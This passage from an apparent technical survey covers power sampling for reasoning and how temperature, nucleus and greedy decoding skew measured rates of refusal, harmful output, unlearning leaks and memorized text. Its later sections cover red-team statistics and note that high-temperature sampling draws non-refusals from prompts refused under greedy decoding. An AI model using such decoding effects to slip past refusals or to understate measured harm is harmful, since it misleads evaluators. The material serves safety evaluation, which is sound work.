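The first token a has only one continuation, so its weight is 0.45² = 0.203 under both temperature and the power distribution. That is less than the other token's weight under temperature (0.303) but more than its weight under the power distribution (0.151). In general, splitting a token's probability evenly among N continuations divides its weight in the power distribution by N^(α−1) and leaves its weight under temperature unchanged. With a power of 4, a token that leads to a single certain continuation outweighs one that leads to 16 equally likely continuations, as long as it is more than an eighth as probable.

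*Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) expresses the power distribution as low-temperature sampling with a correction. The weight of each next token is its probability raised to the power α, multiplied by a look-ahead factor. This factor is the sum of the α-th powers of the probabilities of all the token's possible continuations. In the toy model, it is 1 for a and 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 for b. The last token has no continuations, so power sampling and low-temperature sampling weight it the same way.

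The example of a model that has to add 2 and 2 illustrates why favoring high-probability sequences might help reasoning. The model guesses with probability 0.6 and is then right 55% of the time, or plans with probability 0.4 and is then right 95% of the time. Plain sampling gives the correct answer in 71% of draws. A temperature of 0.25 raises this only to 74%, because it makes the model guess in 83% of draws. Raising the probability of each whole sequence to the power of 4 and renormalizing gives 86%, because the most probable sequence is the one that plans and gets the answer right.

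The example is built so that the good plan has few continuations. If the model could word the same plan in many equally likely ways, the power distribution would give the plan less weight, because its probability would be split among them. High-probability outputs are also worth seeking only if probability tracks correctness, which is more plausible for arithmetic than for stories.

In an early test on ordinary prose, Zhang and colleagues drew complete samples from GPT-2 without adjusting its probabilities. They discarded samples more probable than the point where ratings began to fall, then kept each of the others with a chance that increased with its probability. This method samples from a whole-sequence power distribution with the most probable sequences removed. It did worse than temperature, top-k and nucleus sampling in a comparison with over 38,000 paired ratings. One suspected cause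 was the fixed cutoff, which removed hardly any samples for some prompts and nearly half for others.

### Power sampling on reasoning problems

Nobody can compute the sum in the power distribution for a real model. Karan and Du avoid it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method that needs only the ratio of two probabilities, so that the sum cancels. Their sampler works as follows:

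1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens at temperature 0.25.
2. The sampler picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there to the current end.
3. The sampler accepts or rejects the new version. After ten such attempts, the model adds the next block.

The chance of accepting a new version is the smaller of 1 and

[P(new)^α / P(old)^α] × [Q(old | new) / Q(new | old)]

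where Q(new | old) is the chance that the rewriting step turns the old version into the new one. The second ratio corrects for the versions that rewriting produces too often. In the toy model, with a power of 2 and complete rewrites at temperature 0.5, the sampler always accepts a change from ba to ab but accepts the reverse only half the time. Over many attempts, this moves the share of ab from 40% to the correct 57%.

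Karan and Du used a power of 4 on three models and compared the results with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that here rewarded the models for solving maths problems. MATH500 consists of 500 competition problems, HumanEval of 164 programming tasks, and GPQA Diamond of 198 hard science questions. The figures are percentages of correct answers with one attempt each:

| Model | Test | Plain sampling | Temperature 0.25 | Power sampling | GRPO |
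|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| | HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| | GPQA Diamond | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| | HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| | GPQA Diamond | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| | HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
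| | GPQA Diamond | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

Power sampling came close to reinforcement learning (GRPO) on maths with the two Qwen models and beat it on programming with all three models. The programming result is less impressive because the GRPO models had trained only on maths. GRPO is also a weak baseline for Phi, since it barely improved Phi's maths and made its programming worse. Much of the gain doesn't require a new sampler, since lowering the temperature accounts for 19.4 of the 25.2 points that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained on MATH500.

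Power sampling generated nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling on MATH500, but it kept more variety than reinforcement learning did. Given several attempts at each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved more problems with power sampling than with GRPO, whose results levelled off early.

Ji and colleagues estimate the look-ahead factor from a few trial continuations of each candidate token, and get similar or better scores in as little as a tenth of the time. With Qwen2.5-32B, a larger model, their sampler scored 74.8% on MATH500, compared with 68.2% for sampling at temperature 0.25.

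### Whether the samplers reach their target

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, accept that these methods raise scores but dispute the reason. They ran a sampler like Karan and Du's for 400 steps. At high powers, it accepted almost only more probable versions and then got stuck, as a simple search for higher probability would.

They found a similar problem in Power-SMC, a faster method that extends many partial answers in parallel and periodically copies the promising ones. With 64 partial answers, nearly all the weight fell on about eight of them within 64 tokens, and the final answers came from only six distinct openings. Changing the power made little difference to the output, although it should change the target distribution substantially.

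If these samplers are really just searches, simpler searches should do as well. Talwar and colleagues tried choosing the most probable of several finished answers, by total or by average log-probability. They also tried selecting along the way, by keeping the four most probable of 16 partial answers every 64 tokens and copying them. Lastly, they fine-tuned each model to match the power distribution directly, using the original model's log-probability as the reward. On MATH500, again with a power of 4, the percentages were:

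| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Phi-3.5-mini-instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 39.0 | 73.1 | 38.9 |
| Temperature 0.25 | 63.1 | 75.4 | 41.7 |
| Power-SMC | 70.6 | 76.9 | 46.6 |
| Highest total log-probability | 62.6 | 75.9 | 43.8 |
| Highest average log-probability | 67.2 | 77.0 | 43.8 |
| Selection every 64 tokens | 70.0 | 76.9 | 45.6 |
| Fine-tuning toward the power distribution | collapsed | 78.4 | 43.6 |

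Selection every 64 tokens recovered at least four-fifths of Power-SMC's gain over low-temperature sampling. Choosing among finished answers by average log-probability recovered all of the gain for the instruction-tuned Qwen model but only about half for the other two models. On GPQA Diamond, Power-SMC scored less than a point above low-temperature sampling for the Qwen models and more than a point below it for Phi, so there was little gain to recover. The accuracy tests did not include Karan and Du's own sampler, so the case against it depends on the 400-step runs.

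Fine-tuning came closest to the power distribution, but its results were uneven. It gave the instruction-tuned Qwen model the best scores of any method, including 41.0% on GPQA Diamond against 35.1% at temperature 0.25. On maths, it helped Phi less than Power-SMC did. After fine-tuning, the base Qwen model gave answers that were far too short.

The arithmetic of blank outputs shows how such a collapse can happen. Take the earlier hypothetical model that returns a blank with probability 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ and otherwise writes one of 2⁵⁰ equally likely 50-token answers. With a power of 2, the weights before rescaling are

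blank: (1.1 × 10⁻⁴)² ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁸
all proper answers together: 2⁵⁰ × (2⁻⁵⁰)² ≈ 8.9 × 10⁻¹⁶

The blank becomes about 14 million times as likely as all the proper answers combined, and a power of 1.4 would already make it more likely than all of them together. Temperature 0.5 instead makes the blank less likely. If the first step is a choice between two about equally likely words, the chance of a blank falls from 1 in 9,000 to about 1 in 41 million.

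Talwar and colleagues think that existing samplers avoid short outputs because the samplers never reach the power distribution. Karan and Du's sampler lengthened Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers from 600 tokens to 679 on average, which fits this explanation. It doesn't prove it, because nobody knows how long answers from that model's true power distribution would be.

Better sampling can still beat simply selecting an answer from a batch. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points*, modified Karan and Du's algorithm to rewrite mostly from positions where the model's uncertainty had just jumped, which are more likely to be choices of method than the middle of a calculation. In their tests, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's MATH500 score from 67.4% to 71.9%. They also compared their sampler with choosing the answer with the highest average log-probability from a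 batch that used at least as many tokens. Across two models and three tests, the sampler scored higher in all six comparisons when the batch came from plain sampling and in five of six when it came from low-temperature sampling.

So choosing among finished answers does not recover everything. But Zhou and colleagues did not show that their sampler reaches the power distribution. Its outputs were more probable and more accurate, and a better search would also produce that result.

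### The most probable of a few samples

The two camps conflict less than they seem to, because choosing the most probable of a few samples is very different from searching all sequences for the mode. A small batch rarely contains a rare defect, however probable that defect is compared with any single good answer. For a request to which LLaMA-7B gives an empty answer with its average probability, the chance of drawing at least one is:

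| Number of plain samples | Chance of at least one empty answer |
|---|---|
| 16 | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 67% |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% |

If the empty answer is the mode, choosing the sample with the highest total log-probability returns the empty answer whenever it is in the batch. A batch of 16 samples almost never contains it, but with 100,000 samples the method amounts to exact search. Widening the beam in machine translation has a similar effect, because it improves the output at first and then makes it much worse.

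Even with a small batch, choosing the most probable sample can make a common defect more frequent. If 5% of a model's samples were blank, 56% of batches of 16 would contain a blank, so choosing by total log-probability would return a blank more than half the time. Choosing by average log-probability avoids blanks but favors loops. Length may explain why, for the base Qwen model, choosing by total log-probability did slightly worse than low temperature alone, while choosing by average did better.

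Whether more probable outputs are better also depends on the task. In these experiments, more probable answers to maths problems were more often correct. For prose, ratings fell once probability passed the turning point, so choosing the most probable sample should help only while most samples are less probable than that. Fewer than 0.5% of plain samples passed the turning point for the prompt that Zhang and colleagues plotted, but the share was much larger for other prompts.

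Agreement between samples can also be a better guide than probability. Ji and colleagues included majority voting in their comparison, in which the model attempts each problem 16 times and the most common final answer is chosen. This is minimum Bayes risk decoding with a score of 1 when two final answers match and 0 when they differ. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, voting scored 78.9%, their power sampler 75.8%, and the most probable of 32 answers 68.4%. With Qwen2.5-7B, the power sampler scored 70.8%, voting 67.0%, and the most probable of 32 answers 65.0%.

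## How temperature and nucleus sampling change a measured rate

Temperature and nucleus sampling change how often a model refuses requests or gives dangerous instructions, without changing the model itself. Sharpening the model's distribution this way can help it answer a maths problem correctly, but it distorts measurements of those rates.

### A behavior as a set of sequences

A model can refuse a request in many different words, so refusing corresponds to a set of sequences, not to a single one. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, use a function h that can equal 1 for every output that shows a behavior and 0 for every other output. The rate of the behavior for a prompt x is then the total probability of the set:

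rate = Σ P(y | x) × h(y)

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this the prompt's elicitation probability.

A set of sequences can have a high total probability even when each sequence in it has a low one. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) gives the example of asking GPT-3 for the most populous nation in North America. GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but it gives "U.S. of A." a lower one. Its total probability of naming the United States in some form is the same in both cases because the question is the same, but little of that total goes to the rarer wording. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures this gap as the total probability of all wordings of an answer minus the probability of the listed wording.

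### One refusal and seven ways to comply

Suppose a model has eight possible answers to a request, and the first token determines which one it gives. One answer is a stock refusal with a probability of 0.3. The other seven are compliant answers in different words, with a probability of 0.1 each. The model complies 70% of the time, but the refusal is its most probable answer.

At temperature 0.5, each probability is squared before rescaling. The refusal then has a weight of 0.09 and the compliant answers have a combined weight of 0.07, so the model refuses 56% of the time. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.5 keeps the refusal and only two of the compliant answers, which gives a refusal rate of 0.3/0.5, or 60%. Greedy decoding always refuses, so compliance, the majority behavior under unmodified sampling, never appears.

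If the roles are reversed, with one stock compliant answer at 0.3 and seven refusals at 0.1 each, the error goes the other way:

| Decoding rule | Refusal rate, one refusal and seven compliant answers | Refusal rate, seven refusals and one compliant answer |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 2 | 20% | 80% |
| Plain sampling (temperature 1) | 30% | 70% |
| Temperature 0.8 | 36% | 64% |
| Temperature 0.6 | 47% | 53% |
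| Temperature 0.5 | 56% | 44% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 33% | 67% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.5 | 60% | 40% |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% |

A tester can get different rates without changing the temperature setting, because default temperatures vary. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) lists defaults of 0.6 for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 0.8 for llama.cpp (a program for running open models), and 1.0 for the OpenAI and Anthropic interfaces. In the first version of the example, those defaults would give refusal rates of 47%, 36% and 30%.

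Temperature has two separate effects here. Suppose a behavior with rate r has m equally probable wordings, and the alternative has n. At temperature T, the odds of the behavior are

(r / (1 − r))^(1/T) × (n / m)^(1/T − 1)

Below a temperature of 1, the first factor makes the more common behavior even more common, and the second raises the rate of the behavior with fewer wordings. At temperature 0.5, the odds of a refusal in the first version are (3/7)² × 7, or 9 to 7, so the true refusal rate of 30% becomes 56%. If the model had only one compliant answer, with a probability of 0.7, the second factor would be 1 and the rate would instead fall to 16%. At this temperature, refusals become the majority once there are at least six ways to comply.

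Raising the temperature can also either raise or lower a model's success rate on tests with right and wrong answers. In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) measured how often four models solved individual questions at many temperatures. At temperature 0, a model solves a given question either always or never. As the temperature rose, the success rate on nearly every question either fell from 100% or climbed from 0% to a peak before falling.

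### Where the wordings diverge

It also matters where the answers diverge, because both rules act on one token at a time. Suppose every compliant answer begins with "Sure" and the seven wordings diverge only at the second token. The eight complete answers have the same probabilities as before, and the refusal is still the most probable answer. But the first token is now "Sure" with probability 0.7 or the start of the refusal with probability 0.3. Temperature 0.5 reduces refusals to 16%, while greedy decoding and nucleus sampling with p = 0.5 eliminate them.

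Kempton and Burrell (2025), in *Local Normalization Distortion and the Thermodynamic Formalism of Decoding Strategies*, trace such effects to rescaling the probabilities at every token. In their example, a model continues "The cat sat on" with "a fence" 1% of the time. Top-k sampling with k = 2 leaves four two-word continuations, whose original probabilities total 26%. Rescaling these four once would raise "a fence" to 3.8%, but rescaling at each word raises it to 12.5%. In their tests on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, this distortion was large for top-k and temperature sampling and much smaller for nucleus sampling.

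The order of the two adjustments can also matter. Suppose temperature 0.5 and p = 0.5 are both applied to the original eight answers. If temperature comes first, the refusal has 56% of the probability, so nucleus sampling keeps only that answer and the model always refuses. If truncation comes first, two compliant answers also remain, and the refusal rate is 82%. La Rosa notes that llama.cpp truncates first by default. In La Rosa's main tests at temperatures 0.7 and 1.0, the order changed accuracy by at most 4 points, but those tests used milder truncation.

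### Rare behavior outside the nucleus

Now suppose that one of the seven compliant answers has a probability of 0.09 instead of 0.1, and that the remaining 0.01 belongs to a ninth answer, which is harmful. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.95 keeps the other eight, which total 0.99. The harmful answer's probability becomes zero, so it will never be sampled. Temperature 0.5 without nucleus sampling makes the harmful answer about 16 times rarer, at 1 in 1,600, but it would still appear given enough samples.

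A 1% token is well within the 5% limit on what this setting can remove, which Hewitt and colleagues illustrated with "Donald".

Truncation reduces a behavior's rate to zero only if every sequence showing that behavior contains at least one excluded token, so some rare behaviors survive. A harmful answer that depends on seven successive choices between two equally likely words has a probability of 0.8%, yet nucleus sampling with p = 0.95 excludes none of those words. Truncation can also make surviving sequences more common, because it divides each remaining token's probability by the total probability retained at that step. If the nucleus held exactly 95% of the probability at every step, a surviving 100-token sequence would become 169 times as probable.

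Statisticians can sometimes correct for sampling from the wrong distribution by weighting each sample by its true probability divided by the probability with which it was drawn. At temperature 0.5, each refusal in the original example gets a weight of 0.3/0.5625 and each compliant answer a weight of 0.1/0.0625. The weighted refusal rate is 30% again. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to study rare harmful outputs by sampling from a modified model that produces them more often.

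Reweighting samples to recover the original model's rates works only if the sampling distribution gives a nonzero probability to everything the model can produce. Nucleus sampling breaks this condition because it removes some answers entirely. In an example where the model complies 70% of the time, sampling with p = 0.5 removes five of the seven compliant answers, so the weighted estimate is only 20%. If a setting removes a harmful answer, its rate can't be recovered from the samples.

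### Samples that derail

Plain sampling excludes nothing, but it also draws from the unreliable tail of the vocabulary. Suppose each token has a 0.2% chance of being so unsuitable that the text never recovers. The share of 500-token samples that derail is

1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A test that uses plain sampling would then partly measure derailment. If a model solved a problem in 80% of its intact 500-token answers and in none of its derailed ones, its measured success rate would be 29%.

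Discarding derailed samples creates another bias, because long answers derail more often than short ones. In the original refusal example, if the refusal is 20 tokens long and each compliant answer is 500, about 4% of refusals and 63% of compliant answers derail. Refusals then make up 53% of the intact samples, although the model began a refusal in only 30% of all samples.

Small changes in temperature have a large effect on derailment. Suppose that at each step two suitable tokens share 99.8% of the probability equally, and 1,000 derailing tokens share the other 0.2%:

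| Temperature | Chance of a derailing token at each step | 500-token samples that derail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.001% | 0.5% |
| 1.0 | 0.2% | 63% |
| 1.3 | 3.4% | nearly 100% |

La Rosa tested 13 open models on a multiple-choice benchmark. Between temperatures 0.7 and 1.3, six of them lost 17 to 38 points of accuracy, and the other seven lost at most 10. The additional failures in the first six were outputs that ran to the length limit or never gave an answer, not wrong answers. Truncating the sampling distribution recovered most of the lost accuracy. It didn't improve the other seven models at temperatures 0.7 and 1.0, which suggests that derailment was not a serious problem for them at those settings.

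Truncation cannot always separate derailing tokens from rare but genuine ones. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) proves that if a model never underestimates a token's log-probability by more than δ, dropping every token with a probability below 1 − e^(−δ) removes all tokens that have zero true probability. With δ = 0.05, the cutoff is 4.9%, which would also remove the harmful answer that the model gives 1% of the time.

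### How many samples a rate needs

If a behavior has rate r and the samples are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in n samples is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

A behavior with a rate of 1% has only a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 samples. A 95% chance of seeing a behavior with rate r requires at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − r) samples, which is 299 when r is 1%. The harmful answer at temperature 0.5 would require about 4,700 samples.

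The same formula shows what a clean result can rule out. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive a bound for small medical trials in which no patient has a side effect. At 95% confidence, the upper limit is the rate at which a clean result would still occur 5% of the time:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 100 samples this is about 3%, and 3/n is a good approximation for larger n:

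| Samples | Chance of seeing a 1% behavior | Chance of seeing a 0.1% behavior | Upper limit if none show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 63% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 0.03% |

When some samples do show the behavior, Scholten and colleagues use the general version of this limit, the Clopper–Pearson bound. If one sample in 100 shows the behavior, the upper limit is 4.7%.

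The more familiar error bars use a normal approximation, with a standard error of √(r(1 − r)/n), where r is now the observed rate. If no sample shows the behavior, this formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the true rate were certainly zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that such error bars are usually far too small for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, and recommend other methods.

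A test that finds no harmful outputs can also be weak evidence that one model is safer than another. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. No harmful outputs in 520 independent trials would put the rate below 0.57% at 95% confidence. But a model with a harm rate of 0.1% would pass 59% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.05% would pass 77% of the time.

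Kaur also points out that a harm rate depends on the sampling protocol, the prompts and the scoring as well as the model. 100,000 clean samples would give an upper limit of 0.003% on the rate of the harmful answer that nucleus sampling removed. That limit is correct for nucleus sampling with p = 0.95, but the rate under plain sampling is more than 300 times the limit.

Rates too low to appear in a test can still matter once many people use a model. Jones and colleagues calculate the chance of at least one case across n prompts with rates r₁ to rₙ as

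1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) … (1 − rₙ)

If each prompt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing the behavior, a test of 1,000 prompts will miss it 99% of the time, but a test of a million will almost certainly find it.

### Lowering the temperature to reduce noise

Developers who want steadier scores may be tempted to test at a low temperature. "Don't touch the thermostat!" is the advice of Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, unless the aim is to study the model at that temperature. Miller divides the variance of an average score over n questions into two parts:

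(variance between questions + average variance within questions) / n

A measured success rate has variance partly because some questions are harder than others and partly because a model's answers to the same question vary. Temperature 0 removes the second source of variance but can increase the first, because the model then either always succeeds or always fails on a given question.

Miller's first example is a test of true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, the variance between questions is 1/12 and the average variance within questions is 1/6, for a total of 1/4. At temperature 0, the model always gets a question right if its chance was above one half and wrong otherwise. The variance within questions disappears, but the variance between them triples to 1/4, so the total does not change.

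In the second example, the chances of being right are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1. Temperature 0 reduces the total variance by about 16%, from 2/9 to 3/16, but it also raises the expected score from 67% to 75%. Collecting more questions would make the estimate more precise, but the estimate would converge to 75%, not 67%.

In the original refusal example, lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the refusal rate from 30% to 56%. The standard error for 100 samples also rises, from 4.6 to 5.0 percentage points, because sampling noise is larger when the rate is closer to 50%. Greedy decoding has no sampling noise and gives a refusal rate of 100%.

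Miller recommends asking each question several times and averaging the results. In the first example, two answers per question cut the variance by a third, and four cut it by half. More answers can't cut it by more than two-thirds, because the differences between questions remain. The standard error should be calculated from each question's average, since repeated answers to the same question are not independent evidence about the whole test.

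When a single token decides the result, the tester can read its probability directly instead of sampling. In the refusal example, the first token's probabilities give the 30% rate exactly. This doesn't work when a model reasons at length before it answers, so Miller recommends repeated sampling at the original temperature for those tests.

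## Which decoding rule should measure a model's dispositions

Evaluators use the rates they measure to describe a model's dispositions, meaning how it tends to behave in a given kind of situation. Several research groups have tested the same models under more than one decoding rule, and the measured rates sometimes changed enough to reverse a conclusion, such as whether a model had forgotten a topic or which of two models had memorized more of its training text.

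### Knowledge that training should have removed

Developers sometimes train a finished model further to make it forget something, such as private data or a copyrighted book. This is called unlearning, and developers usually check the result with greedy decoding. Scholten and colleagues tested a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. They asked it questions about the books and counted an answer as a leak if it contained the relevant keyword. Under greedy decoding, the knowledge seemed to be gone. They then sampled answers at random and computed an upper confidence limit on each question's leak rate. This limit was above 10% for 38% of the questions.

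Sample size explains little of the high upper limit here, although a small sample can raise such a limit. Their standard procedure used 1,024 answers per question and a confidence level of 99%. If no answers leaked, the limit would be about 0.45%. For it to exceed 10%, about 80 answers (8%) had to leak. The limit applies only to nucleus sampling with p = 0.9, the rule they used, so answers from plain sampling could leak more often.

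Greedy decoding was a better guide to the average in a second test, on facts about invented authors, where the average score of the random answers matched the greedy score for two unlearning methods. But the individual answers varied considerably, and even an occasional leak of private data can do harm. When Scholten and colleagues gave three small models harmful requests from a public set of 100, random answers were also more harmful on average than greedy ones.

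Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measured how leaks accumulate when someone asks the same question repeatedly. Their measure is the expected score of the most revealing of k answers:

leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, Sₖ)]

If each answer scores 1 for containing the forgotten fact and 0 otherwise, the metric is the chance that at least one of k answers leaks the fact. The estimate averages over every subset of k answers from the 200 drawn per question. For example, if 5 of the 200 answers leak, 34% of the subsets of 16 contain a leak.

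The table gives their results for a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on the invented authors, under plain sampling:

| Model | 1 answer | 16 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 29% | 72% | 89% |
| Retrained without the data | 17% | 45% | 62% |
| NPO | 21% | 56% | 75% |
| NPO with an entropy penalty | 25% | 59% | 76% |
| BLUR-NPO | 11% | 37% | 55% |
| LoUK | 5% | 29% | 60% |
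| RULE | 0.1% | 1% | 4% |

The second row is a control, a model that was never trained on the facts to be forgotten. It still produced the right answer to 62% of the questions within 128 tries, so many of the answers must be guessable. In a similar test on news articles, one question was about the new number for bus route 666 to Hel, a town in Poland. Models that had undergone unlearning gave the correct number, 669, in at least one of 64 answers, but so did a model that was never trained on the article.

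A leak rate that rises with k is therefore weak evidence of remaining knowledge unless it exceeds the control's rate. The leak rate of NPO, a widely used unlearning method, exceeds the control's at every k, while BLUR-NPO's stays below it. Which method leaks less can also depend on k, since LoUK leaks less than BLUR-NPO in a single answer but more across 128.

Scholten and colleagues had proposed the entropy penalty as a remedy, which makes a model's answers on the forgotten topic less varied so that randomly sampled answers stay close to the greedy one. It did not reduce leaks in this test. Reisizadeh and colleagues instead propose RULE, which samples the model's answers during training and trains against those that leak. Its leak rates are very low, partly because training and the final evaluation use the same kind of automatic score to detect leaks.

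The sampling settings mattered as much as the number of answers. With nucleus sampling at p = 0.2, the leak rate barely rose with k, even at temperature 1, but with p = 1 it rose even at temperature 0.2. Suppose the most probable next token has a probability of 0.5 and a token that starts a leak has 0.3. At p = 0.2, the nucleus contains only the most probable token, so all 128 draws choose it. At temperature 0.2 without truncation, the leaking token has a chance of about 7% and is almost certain to appear within 128 draws.

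### Memorized training text

To test whether a model has memorized a passage, developers usually give it the beginning and check whether greedy decoding reproduces the rest, the target, word for word. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, give an example where this test fails. The model's greedy output matched the first 36 tokens of the target, but the next correct token was the second most probable, so greedy decoding chose a different one and never returned to the target. The full target was still more probable than the greedy output, and top-k sampling with k = 40 would reproduce it in 16.2% of draws.

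A single run of the network is enough to compute the probability of one exact text, without sampling. That probability determines how many samples someone would need to draw for a given chance of seeing the text at least once.

Hayes and colleagues applied this to 10,000 emails from the training data of the Pythia models, using 50 tokens from each email as the prompt and the next 50 as the target. For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, greedy decoding reproduced 1.3% of the targets, while top-k sampling could reproduce up to 9.04% given enough draws. For the 12-billion-parameter model, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%.

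With unlimited draws, a model will eventually produce even a text it never memorized, if top-k sampling allows every token in it. The researchers therefore ran the same calculation on emails from a different collection, which the model had not seen. Within 500,000 draws, 4.4% of the training emails had at least a 90% chance of appearing, compared with 0.3% of the unseen ones, so most of the matches come from memorization.

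Greedy decoding can also overstate the risk. For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the share of passages with an even chance of appearing reached the greedy figure only after about 17 draws, and the share with a 99.9% chance reached it only after about 169. Both counts correspond to a probability of about 4% per draw, so someone who makes only one or two attempts would usually extract less than the greedy figure suggests.

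The choice of rule can reverse a comparison between models. Greedy decoding extracted more from Pythia with 1 billion parameters than from GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion, but under top-k sampling GPT-Neo reproduced more for every number of samples drawn.

A model can reveal a passage without reproducing it exactly. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, also counted versions that differ from the original by up to five token edits. For a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, the first-generation Llama model with 13 billion parameters had a 14.3% chance of producing the exact text. Its greedy output was a slightly different version, with a 14.8% chance, so checking the greedy output for an exact match would have missed the passage. The near-copies together had a chance of at least 71.6%.

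Measuring this by sampling takes a lot of computation. Cooper and colleagues estimate that it would take about 100,000 samples to reliably measure a passage with a 0.1% chance of being generated. They use a beam search with k = 20 instead, limited to the 40 most probable tokens at each step. It returns up to 800 texts with their exact probabilities, and adding up the probabilities of the near-copies gives a lower bound on the total. This takes about as much computation as 20 samples. Beam search tends to return many versions of the same text, which is a drawback in writing but helps in finding near-copies.

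On 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2, with 32 billion parameters, the extraction rates were:

| What counts as a match | Greedy output | Chance of at least 0.1% under top-k sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text | 0.61% | 1.42% |
| Up to five token edits | 1.62% | 2.57% |

On 5,000 Wikipedia passages written after the model's training data ended, the rates were close to zero. Allowing small edits raised the greedy rate about as much as switching to probabilities did. The definition of the behavior can therefore matter as much as the decoding rule.

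### Refusals that change between runs

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four post-trained models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. (A seed is the number that starts a random number generator.) Another model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged whether each answer refused, partly complied or complied. A request "flips" if its answers do not all receive the same label:

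| Model | Refusals | Flips, 5 runs at temperature 0 | Flips, 5 runs at temperature 1 | Flips, all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 78.5% | 4.9% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3% | 5.1% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 81.3% | 9.2% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 92.5% | 12.0% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

Flip rates depend on the number of runs as well as the model. A request that a model refuses 95% of the time would flip in 23% of tests with five runs and in 64% of tests with 20. Part of the increase in the last column therefore comes from the extra runs.

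The flips at temperature 0 are more surprising, since greedy decoding should give the same output every time. But small rounding differences in a graphics processor can change which token has the highest probability. Llama's five greedy answers were identical for 73.4% of the requests, but Qwen 2.5's were identical for only 17.6%. The judge also made errors, giving different labels to identical answers for 9 of the 154 requests where all five of Qwen 2.5's answers were the same.

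The flip rate also depends on how answers are labeled. The average over the four models fell from 24.9% to 17.8% when partial compliance was counted as compliance, and to 11.4% when it was counted as refusal. Using a different judge, Llama 3.1 70B, raised Llama 3.1 8B's flip rate from 27.3% to 32%. Flips were also concentrated in certain kinds of request. At least five of the 20 answers differed from the most common label for 89% of the requests for copyrighted text, 22% of those about hacking, and none of the 15 about self-harm.

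Larsen concludes that one run per request is not enough at higher temperatures. At temperature 1, a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority label of the five runs for 90.3% of requests. Under greedy decoding the figure was 98.7%, but this measures only how often greedy runs agree with each other, not whether the greedy label is the usual one under sampling.

A majority label also doesn't show how often a model complies. If a model complies with a request in 8 of 20 runs, the label is still "refusal". Larsen recommends at least three samples per request, which is reasonable for finding the majority label, but if a model complies 10% of the time, all three samples will be refusals 73% of the time.

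Higher temperatures do not always produce more compliance. In Larsen's tests, full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%, possibly because more of the answers were incoherent. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) sampled at temperatures up to 2 and truncated the distribution to keep the text readable. For each of seven models, they drew ten samples per prompt, using only prompts the model had refused under greedy decoding. On average, 91.9% of the samples were still coherent refusals. Depending on the model, 14.5% to 38.2% of these prompts had at least one coherent answer that was not a refusal.

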